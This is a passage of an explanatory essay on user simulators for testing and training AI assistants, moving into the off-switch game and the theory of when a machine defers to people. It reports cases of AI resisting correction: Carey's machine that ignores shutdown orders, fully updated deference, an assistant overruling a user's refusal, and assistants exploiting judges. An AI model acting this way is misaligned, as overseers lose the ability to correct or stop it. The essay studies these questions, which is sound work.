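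A more successful method has a model repeatedly revise the prompts and keeps those that produce the most human-like conversations. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a program writes a range of personas for each task, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious sceptic. A classifier trained on Zhou and colleagues' human conversations estimates how human each simulated conversation looks. Another score rewards personas that cover the full range of human behaviour. With GPT-5.4-Mini as the retail customer, the average of the index's four behavioural scores rose from 47.2 to 74.7, compared with 87.8 for people. Personas that a model wrote in one attempt raised it only to 48.7.

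The method optimises some of the same features that the index counts, so part of this gain is unsurprising. But when human judges read conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer, they also took the improved customers for people 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator. The higher figure is about as often as they recognised real people. Prompting can therefore work, even though the persona prompt failed, but developers need human conversations to find out which prompts work, and conversations from an online shop may not help with another kind of service.

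### Newer simulators

Newer models have since replaced most of the 31 that Zhou and colleagues compared, but the GPT-5.4-Mini results suggest that newer models don't automatically behave more like people. The choice of simulator also still matters a great deal. When Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with seven simulators, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the success rate on retail tasks ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%.

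Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulators followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction. Most often it gave information before the agent asked, although every simulator had been told to wait. In one conversation, the customer claimed to be switching off a phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed. Another model judged these violations, with only a small human check. The study measures how well simulators follow instructions, not how closely they resemble people, since a customer that followed every instruction could still be far too polite.

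It is also hard to tell when a simulator has gone wrong, because it can evidently write like a person and still give its approval when a person would refuse. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users that were working with agents on things like web apps. The faults included approving broken work, favouring one agent and pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and some of their combined scores even rose when users accepted broken work. The new measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten, but they designed them in response to these failures.

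### Checking simulations on a human sample

The human data in these comparisons have weaknesses too. Participants were playing a role, and nobody lost money if the agent cancelled the wrong order. Real customers might be angrier, or more careful to check what they were agreeing to. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants hadn't made a reasonable effort. In a trial of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the final sample may lack some genuine human behaviour. Their counts of emotional or accusatory words cover all messages, including those unrelated to an error by the agent.

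Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulation for broad comparisons of agents, followed by a smaller set of tasks completed with people that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. They say researchers should then report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same. This seems sensible, because simulated customers are cheap enough to repeat a task hundreds of times and a fairly small human sample can reveal a 14-point error.

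It is still largely unknown whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because neither τ-bench study with people compared different agents. The ranking would be right if simulation raised every agent's score equally, but an agent that handles terse or irritated customers well would gain little from simulated customers who are neither. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on real users' sessions, the simulator that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. The ranking should therefore be tested directly with a sample of people.

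The sample also has to include the right people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50% of tasks with simulated customers, 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. A company that had checked its simulation only against speakers of Standard American English might have concluded that it was accurate, and would have missed the lower success rate for AAVE speakers.

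## Assistants trained against simulated users

A company that tests its agent on overly cooperative simulated customers gets a misleading success rate, which it can correct with a small human sample. If it also trains the agent on those customers, correcting the rate doesn't fix the agent, which has already learned to serve customers who are more cooperative than real ones. Several groups have therefore tried to make simulated users more realistic, and one has checked with real people whether this produces a better assistant.

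### The training loop

Ordinary training on human judgments rewards one answer at a time. This gives an assistant little reason to ask a clarifying question, such as whether a hotel guest could move her meeting, because the question only improves later replies. Recorded conversations can't show how a user would respond to the new assistant, since the people in them were responding to a different one, but a simulator can generate a response to whatever the new assistant has just written.

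Suh and colleagues use a typical version of the loop. The assistant can't see the simulated user's goal. The simulator writes a message, the assistant replies, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges. Two LLM judges that know the goal then score the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant helped, and the average score is the reward.

The training program runs five conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If the rewards are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the average is 6.4. The program then adjusts the assistant to make its replies in the two above-average conversations more likely and its replies in the other three less likely. One training run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors, four of which were used only to run the judges.

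### The user as the assistant's environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the actions of the model in training. A thermostat's environment is the room it heats. An assistant's environment is mainly the user, whose next message creates the situation that the assistant has to deal with. If $c_t$ is the conversation after $t$ exchanges, $u$ a user's message and $a$ a reply, the probability of a whole conversation is

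$$\prod_t P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_{\text{assistant}}(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

Training changes only the second factor. Once the assistant is in use, real people replace the simulator, which changes the first factor, so the assistant may face conversations unlike any it had with the simulator.

Suppose a conversation scores 8 if the assistant asks a clarifying question and the user answers it, 3 if it asks and the user leaves, and 6 if the assistant guesses. If simulated users answer 95% of the questions, asking scores 7.75 on average, so the assistant learns to ask. If only half of real users answer, asking averages only 5.5 and guessing would be better, but the assistant can't learn this from training with the simulated users.

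Suh and colleagues describe role-playing simulators as nearly deterministic in this sense, whereas real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The resulting difference in an assistant's performance with simulated and real people is called a *sim-to-real gap*, a term from robotics. Roboticists vary features such as friction during simulated training so that a robot doesn't come to depend on one setting. It is harder to know which variations are realistic for simulated users, and recorded human messages are one way to find out.

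### CollabLLM and UserLM

*CollabLLM* (2025), an influential method for training assistants to collaborate over several turns, used a role-playing simulator. To keep the simulated user from being too cooperative, the prompt instructs the model to minimise effort, make vague demands at first and occasionally misspell words. Suh and colleagues reprint this prompt and use it for their basic role-player, so their experiment also tests whether such instructions are enough.

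Naous and colleagues introduced UserLM, their fine-tuned simulator, later that year. They found that better assistants made worse simulators, and that fine-tuning worked better when it started from a model with no assistant training. UserLM's opening messages scored 94.6% on a measure of variety, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o playing the user. UserLM also kept to its goal more reliably when the assistant suggested doing something else.

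When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with UserLM as the simulated user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's performance as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. UserLM is clearly harder for the assistant to work with, but a simulator can be either harder or easier than real people, and training with a harder one doesn't necessarily produce a better assistant.

### Changing only the simulator

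Suh and colleagues tested this directly. They trained copies of a small assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and varied only the user simulator. The judges and training method were the same for every copy, and all the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants at once. Participants picked a topic they could relate to. After each message, they saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply and lasted at least five turns.

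The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), counting ties as half a win, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player. Participants often found the simulator-trained assistant's writing more personal and natural, though it tended to lose when they wanted something short. They described the role-player-trained assistant's writing as thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

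A 58% win rate is a real but modest improvement. Fine-tuning can't be credited with all of it, because the fine-tuned simulator also started every training conversation with a real user's first message, while the basic role-player generated its own.

### Real openings, personas and size

Results from WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, can be used to separate out the effect of the opening message. The assistant receives a recorded conversation and writes only the final reply, which other models check against a list of about 11 requirements. Suh and colleagues used different judge models for WildBench than for training.

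| What the assistant trained with | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real first messages added 3 points, while personas added 1.1, which could be chance. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with personas had a 51.0% win rate against the one trained without them. Suh and colleagues used just three special personas, so a richer set might do better. Fine-tuning had a clear effect beyond that of real first messages. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a 60.0% win rate against the one whose role-player also began with real messages.

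Suh and colleagues trained the assistant in the last row without simulated users. They had it write the next reply in recorded conversations, and the judges scored that reply. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which complicates the case for simulation. But WildBench favours it, because the test also consists of writing one reply to a recorded conversation. In full conversations with five different simulators, it scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points out of 100 lower than the other assistant. The study with people didn't include it, so it is unclear whether real users would notice any advantage from simulating the later turns.

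A larger model improved the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-player. Replacing the role-player's model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements met from 57.7% to 59.2%, not a significant gain. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the shares were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, so even the smallest did slightly better than the largest role-player. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger general model writes more fluently but no more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

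The benefit also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one trained with the basic role-player. The two did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, and whether the assistant can find it doesn't depend on how realistic the simulator was. The study with people used only writing tasks, where fine-tuning the simulator helps most, so the 58.1% probably overstates the benefit across all of an assistant's work.

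### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

Developers often evaluate an assistant with the same simulator that trained it. To find out how misleading this is, Suh and colleagues paired their assistants with other simulators and had the training judges score the conversations out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
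|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator seemed to improve by 20 points when tested with that simulator, but people liked it no better than before. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row of the results, including those for simulators not used in its training. Its lead over an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on.

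Suh and colleagues propose testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained against as a practical substitute for testing them with people. In their data, such tests rank the two trained assistants correctly. The tests are less reliable for judging whether training helped at all, since the assistant trained against the role-player still scored 12 points above the untrained one when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Part of the apparent gain probably came from learning what the judges reward, a form of overoptimization that a more realistic simulated user wouldn't prevent.

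In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 difficult behaviours, such as keeping a requirement secret or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it scored an average of 29.5 across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The advantage held with all nine unfamiliar users in the test, but they were all simulated, so this test doesn't show whether it would hold with real people.

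Like reward models, fine-tuned simulators can become less reliable as training changes the assistant. The assistant may lead the conversation into situations absent from the simulator's data and learn to exploit the simulator's unrealistic reactions. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few further turns, or repeatedly collecting new human conversations with the updated assistant. Short simulations limit these errors, but the assistant can't learn to plan as far ahead. Collecting new conversations avoids this trade-off but brings back the cost simulation was meant to save.

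### A deliberately bad assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google tested how well a simulator copes with an unfamiliar assistant, using one they had made bad on purpose. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a version that misread keywords, talked about irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue badly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, their frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

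Meshi and colleagues then built two simulators using only conversations with the good assistant. One was fine-tuned on them, and the other received three similar human conversations as examples before each message. When paired with the bad assistant, these simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. A simulator with only a prompt was instructed to quit if it got too annoyed, but it mostly stayed polite and patient, as Meshi and Goldman (2026) report in a shorter article also titled *ConvApparel*.

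This suggests that the simulators had learned something about how people react to poor service, beyond copying phrases. But the test covered only one kind of bad assistant. Participants also knew they were using a prototype that might perform poorly, so real customers may be less patient. None of the simulators could pass as human. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average 0.4% probability of being real.

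An LLM judge's estimates of satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.165 with the participants' own reports. Human raters who read the conversations did no better, at 0.155, but they agreed much more closely with the LLM judge, at 0.579. Developers often validate a judge by comparing it with human raters. That comparison would have made this judge look fairly good, because the judge and the raters were making similar guesses about someone else's experience.

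### Simulators that rate the assistant

If outside judges can't tell how satisfied a user is, the simulator itself might do better. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each message. It contains a thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note on whether the user is about to criticise, praise or simply continue. The assistant never sees this evaluation, but the training program can use the rating as the reward, without a separate judge.

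The training data came from WildChat, which records what users typed but not what they thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore read each conversation up to the user's next message and inferred what the user had been thinking. It produced 238,636 of these inferred private evaluations, and the simulators learned to reproduce them.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models infer users' unstated reasons and reactions. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with AI models and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The researchers then asked three leading models to infer these notes, also showing them the user's next message where there was one. Another model rated how similar the guesses were to the notes, from 1 to 5. For reactions to the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 2.87, slightly below the level for partial overlap.

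Naous and colleagues did compare their simulators' ratings with real ones, using 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on maths or a document and then rated it. The table shows rank correlations with these ratings, and in the last column with Gemini's inferred ratings on WildChat:

| Size of simulator (parameters) | Prompted only, real ratings | Trained, real ratings | Trained, Gemini's inferences |
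|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.394 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.426 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.449 |

Training helped the two smaller simulators significantly, so Gemini's inferences evidently contain some information about what users think. Larger trained simulators matched Gemini better, but their correlation with people's ratings stayed at about 0.4, perhaps because the inferences they learned from were no more accurate.

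The clearest benefit was that training a small assistant with the simulator's own ratings took about 55% less computation than training it with the same simulator and a separate judge ($2.45 \times 10^{19}$ operations instead of $5.48 \times 10^{19}$). The assistant met 41.4% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 41.1% with the judge and 28.8% before training. Most of the reduction comes from dropping the judge, since a prompted simulator that gave its own ratings used even less computation and reached 40.5%.

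These results support Suh and colleagues only weakly. With a separate judge, the assistant trained against a plain fine-tuned simulator scored 40.6% and the one trained against a prompted simulator scored 39.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The conversations had only three turns, which may have been too few for a more realistic simulated user to make a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the users' reactions and also graded the assistants trained on them, so its grades are not an independent test of whether the training worked. No real users tried these assistants.

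### What conversation logs leave out

Real messages clearly improve a simulator's style and variety, but they improve its pushback less completely. In turns where real WildChat users had criticised the assistant, the 12-billion-parameter simulator with private evaluations also criticised it 60% of the time, compared with 51% for a model of the same size with only a prompt. An assistant that trains with this simulator will still go uncriticised for many replies that real users would have complained about.

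Users also don't express everything that bothers them. One of Jin and colleagues' participants asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. The participant privately found it generic and noticed that it ignored the conference they were attending, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Across the dataset, the private notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. A simulator trained only on the messages would learn not to complain in many of the cases where people were dissatisfied.

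Developers can recover some of this by asking users. Jin and colleagues had a small model revise the replies that had disappointed people, using either the private notes or the users' next messages as a guide, and then trained it to prefer the revised versions. On a test of following instructions, its win rate rose from 24.6% to 47.9% with the notes and to 44.0% with the messages. Some of the difference may be because the notes revealed more bad replies to learn from. However, people can only report thoughts they are aware of, and writing them down may change how they judge the assistant.

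The end of a conversation is especially hard to interpret. Fine-tuned simulators are much better than role-players at stopping when real users did. But a guest who leaves because her booking is sorted out and one who gives up and phones the hotel can produce identical logs. Unless someone asks the guests why they left, neither a simulator nor an assistant trained with it can learn the difference.

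Logs also can't represent people who aren't in them. Suh and colleagues kept only English conversations, which removed more than 40% of the conversations left after deleting duplicates. The original logs were already missing people who had given up on chatbots or had never thought to ask one for help with a particular problem. A developer could write personas for these people, but their wishes would again be a language model's prediction.

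## The off-switch game and the information in a real refusal

Asking the hotel guest can give an assistant new information, whereas predicting her answer uses only data it already has. A simple game from AI safety research can be used to calculate the value of her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let a person switch it off, but the same calculation applies to any request for approval.

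### The value of asking

In the game, a machine is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. The machine aims to do what is best for her, and it has three options. It can act at once, which gives her $U$, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the machine off. In the hotel case, the action is cancelling the room, and switching off means leaving the booking alone.

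A person who chooses well allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. A machine that doesn't ask has to make the same choice whatever $U$ turns out to be, so the most it can expect is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The value of asking is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

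$\Delta$ is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, and so its average is at least as large as both $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. If the machine thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, $\Delta$ is greater than zero, even if the machine is fairly sure the action is good.

Suppose the assistant thinks that cancelling the room is worth +10 to the guest with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because she may still need it. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the assistant asks, she agrees in the good case and refuses in the bad one, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The whole gain of 6 comes from her refusals, because when she agrees, the assistant does what it would have done anyway.

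Now suppose the assistant consults a simulated guest built from its own beliefs. Cancelling is worth 1 on average under those beliefs, so the simulated guest agrees and the assistant cancels the room. The average result is still 1, the same as asking nobody, because the simulated guest also agrees in the 30% of cases where the real guest would have refused.

Making the simulated guest refuse more often doesn't help by itself. If it refuses 30% of the time at random, consulting it is worth only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch-off unrelated to $U$ to a lightning strike, and show that a machine never gains by waiting for one. A simulator that refuses as often as real people do is therefore still useless as a check unless it tends to refuse in the same cases.

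### Why a simulation adds no new evidence

The example follows from a general result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $D$ be the data the assistant holds about the guest, and $Z$ anything it computes from them, such as a simulated answer. Then

$$I(U;Z) \le I(U;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The simulated answer can't contain more information about what she wants than the data did. Adding randomness to the simulation doesn't change this, since random numbers have no connection to her wishes.

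*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses the inequality to explain why training a model on its own output tends to make it worse, while training it with an outside signal can improve it. An outside signal $S$, such as the guest's real answer, can add at most $I(U;S \mid D)$, the information it gives about $U$ beyond the existing data $D$.

Li and colleagues describe an LLM judge that had to infer users' requirements from their conversations and decide whether answers met them. The team repeatedly trained the judge on its own earlier verdicts. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them in each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms looked plausible throughout.

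*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result about decisions. It extends the game so that the machine and the person may each observe only part of the situation. If the person's observations depend on the situation only through what the machine has observed, the machine loses nothing by never consulting her. This condition holds exactly for a simulated guest, but it would be an odd assumption about a real one.

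Both results concern data that the assistant already has. A simulator that another developer trained on real users' messages can add information about how people generally react, which is one reason fine-tuned simulators can improve an assistant. But it can't reveal that this guest promised the room to a friend yesterday unless that promise is in its data.

This reasoning seems to prove too much, because it also implies that the chess program AlphaZero could have learned nothing by playing against itself. Yet AlphaZero became stronger than any human player using only the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theory misses this because it assumes unlimited computing power. The rules of chess already determine every good move, but an observer with limited computing power gains usable information by working the moves out.

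Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They trained language models to predict patterns generated by simple rules. One rule produced patterns so regular that there was little to learn, another produced what looked like noise, and a third produced complex structure that the models learned slowly. Computation can therefore produce usable information, but it doesn't always.

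The objection is correct, so a simulated guest can be worth consulting. In the hotel example, the bad case has a probability of 30%. Suppose two thirds of that comes from cases where an old email shows that she needs the room, but the assistant hasn't connected the email with the booking. If the simulation makes the connection, the assistant keeps the room in those cases. Consulting the simulation is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 5, compared with 1 without it. But the real guest's answer is still worth 7, because the remaining 10% depends on something that isn't in the assistant's data. Unlike the rules of chess, which determine which moves win, a person's emails and calendar don't determine everything she wants.

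### Mistakes and the cost of asking

Real people make mistakes, so a real answer is worth less than the basic game implies. If the guest gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$ in both the good and the bad case, deferring to her is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e$$

This falls to 1, the value of cancelling without asking, when $e = 6/13$, or about 46%. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so asking the guest is worthwhile even if her answers are only slightly more accurate than that.

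A more confident machine has less reason to tolerate errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. In one version, the assistant thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. In another, the range is −10 to 90. The same calculation as above gives the error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile:

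| Possible values of $U$ | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Asking stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (70%) or −20 (30%) | 1 | 7 | 46% errors |
| −40 to 60, all equally likely | 10 | 18 | 31% errors |
| −10 to 90, all equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% errors |

In the last case, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, and the loss is small if she wouldn't. An error rate of just over 1% then makes it better to book without asking. Neth points out that people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves about what they want, so a rate like this is realistic. A machine that aims to do what is best for people therefore won't necessarily defer to them.

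Sometimes not deferring is clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, and that a person allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, comparing the action with being switched off. Here $e$ is about 2.718, and a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone person. If $\beta$ is 10, the guest wrongly refuses the good cancellation 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring to her is worth about 4.4. Researchers have begun to measure how often people make such mistakes with coding agents.

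Asking also takes up the person's time, which the original game ignores. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust the machine or oversee it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) subtracts one amount from the payoff when the machine asks and another when the person checks the proposal. If the person approves without checking, asking only lowers the payoff. In the hotel example, asking a guest who makes no mistakes is worthwhile as long as the two amounts add up to less than 6.

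The person may also lack information that the machine has. In an example by Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
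|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether it may run the code, without saying which version the code is for, the user's best policy is to agree only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is minor, and asks only about the newer code. That raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. But if the assistant always asked and told her which version the code was for, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Running the older code without asking is better only when the assistant's request leaves out the version.

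### Approval-directed agents

Some proposals deliberately rely on predicted approval. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. For each possible action, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate the action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate anything. A goal-directed agent would instead look for whatever action produces a particular outcome.

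Simulated feedback lets one person oversee many agents, or an agent that makes billions of small decisions. The agent can also predict what the person would say after hours of thought with help from computers and assistants, although nobody could give each decision that much attention. That considered judgment should be a better guide than a quick thumbs-up.

Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail less badly. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. An approval-directed agent with a careless overseer will probably just do careless work, which the overseer is likely to notice. The agent doesn't need a perfect model of its overseer, since even a crude one would predict disapproval of losing control. But the agent can't do better than its overseer can recognise. In chess, it would play the moves that look good to the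 overseer, even if it could find better ones.

How the overseer rates actions also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse if the agent drives across, and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. The overseer's ratings should therefore reflect how bad a collapse would be, or penalise crossing without knowing that the bridge is safe.

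A system that only predicts whether a user would say yes has the same weakness. If wrongly cancelling the guest's room left her worse off by 40 instead of 20, cancelling would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, even though she would still agree 70% of the time.

In the off-switch game, an approval-directed agent is a machine that consults a simulated person, so its prediction gives it no new evidence about $U$. But the overseer can also rate the action of asking him. In the original hotel example, a sensible overseer would rate asking above cancelling, because asking is worth 7 and cancelling is worth 1. Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, the agent should sometimes have to consult the real overseer even if it correctly knows what he wants, because otherwise it wouldn't ask when it wrongly believes it knows. Christiano also warns that very long reflection could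 change the overseer's priorities, so predicting what he would say after a few hours of thought is safer than predicting what he would say after years.

### Wrong models of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves, within a model, that a robot can serve a person better by occasionally disobeying her. In the model, she repeatedly gives the robot orders, and it uses them to infer what she wants. If its assumptions about her are correct, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and it does better whenever she isn't perfectly rational. It still needs her real orders, because they are its evidence about her preferences.

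The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. An assistant that assumes the hotel guest cares only about price and convenience might also disobey too often. If she refuses to cancel an expensive room because a friend is counting on it, the assistant will find no reason for her refusal and may dismiss it as an error.

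Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how many of them its model would have led it to carry out. If the answer isn't nearly all, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the long term, they want robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now they advise erring on the side of obedience.

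*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in a machine's model can disable the safeguard meant to catch it. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person supervising it knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the machine calculates the −50 outcome as +54. A machine with this error always takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that continuing is better. Overall, the −50 outcome happens 5% of the time because of this error, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the game can otherwise yield.

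If the machine has a fixed rule to shut down whenever the person orders it to, she can order the safe action and then stop the machine if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The rule helps because it doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of whether shutting down is a good idea. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations in which the module works.

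### Fully updated deference

Even a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want may stop deferring to them as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which hopes to make AI safe by keeping it uncertain in this way.

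Yudkowsky argues that an uncertain machine defers because people have information about $U$ that it lacks. It could do even better by observing people until it has learned this information, and then acting by itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If its learning method has led it to the wrong conclusion, it will resist correction as firmly as a machine that had the wrong goal from the start. It may avoid being switched off even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee what it will conclude.

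The hotel example shows how the value of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Probability that cancelling is good | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Value of asking | Asking stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% errors |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% errors |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% errors |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | any errors |

The last row agrees with a result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If a machine is certain of $U$, deferring is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake.

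These figures depend on the assistant's own confidence, which may be too high. If it is 99% sure in cases where cancelling is right only 70% of the time, and guests give the wrong answer 5% of the time, it will calculate that asking is worth 9.4 and cancelling 9.7, so it will cancel without asking. Asking is actually worth 6.35 and cancelling 1. A more overconfident assistant would gain more from a real answer but is less likely to ask for one.

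A defender of the Berkeley approach can reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it, so the trouble comes from wrong models and not from learning. This seems right, but the machine can't easily check whether its model is correct. Even if its model of a person's values is perfect, she may have information it lacks. For example, the guest might have heard an hour ago that the meeting had moved.

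Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about $U$. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats deference as depending on both the machine's calibration and its other sources of information.

Asking also isn't the same as deferring. In Neth's last example, if Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, an assistant that listens to her but makes its own decision will book the hotel even if she refuses. It calculates only about a 16% chance that her refusal is a mistake, but if it is, booking would be worth 45 to her on average, and if it isn't, booking would leave her only 5 worse off. The assistant has treated her refusal as evidence and overruled it. If her refusal should stop the assistant anyway, the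 reason must be something other than evidence, such as her right to decide how her money is spent.

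## Hypothetical consent in moral philosophy

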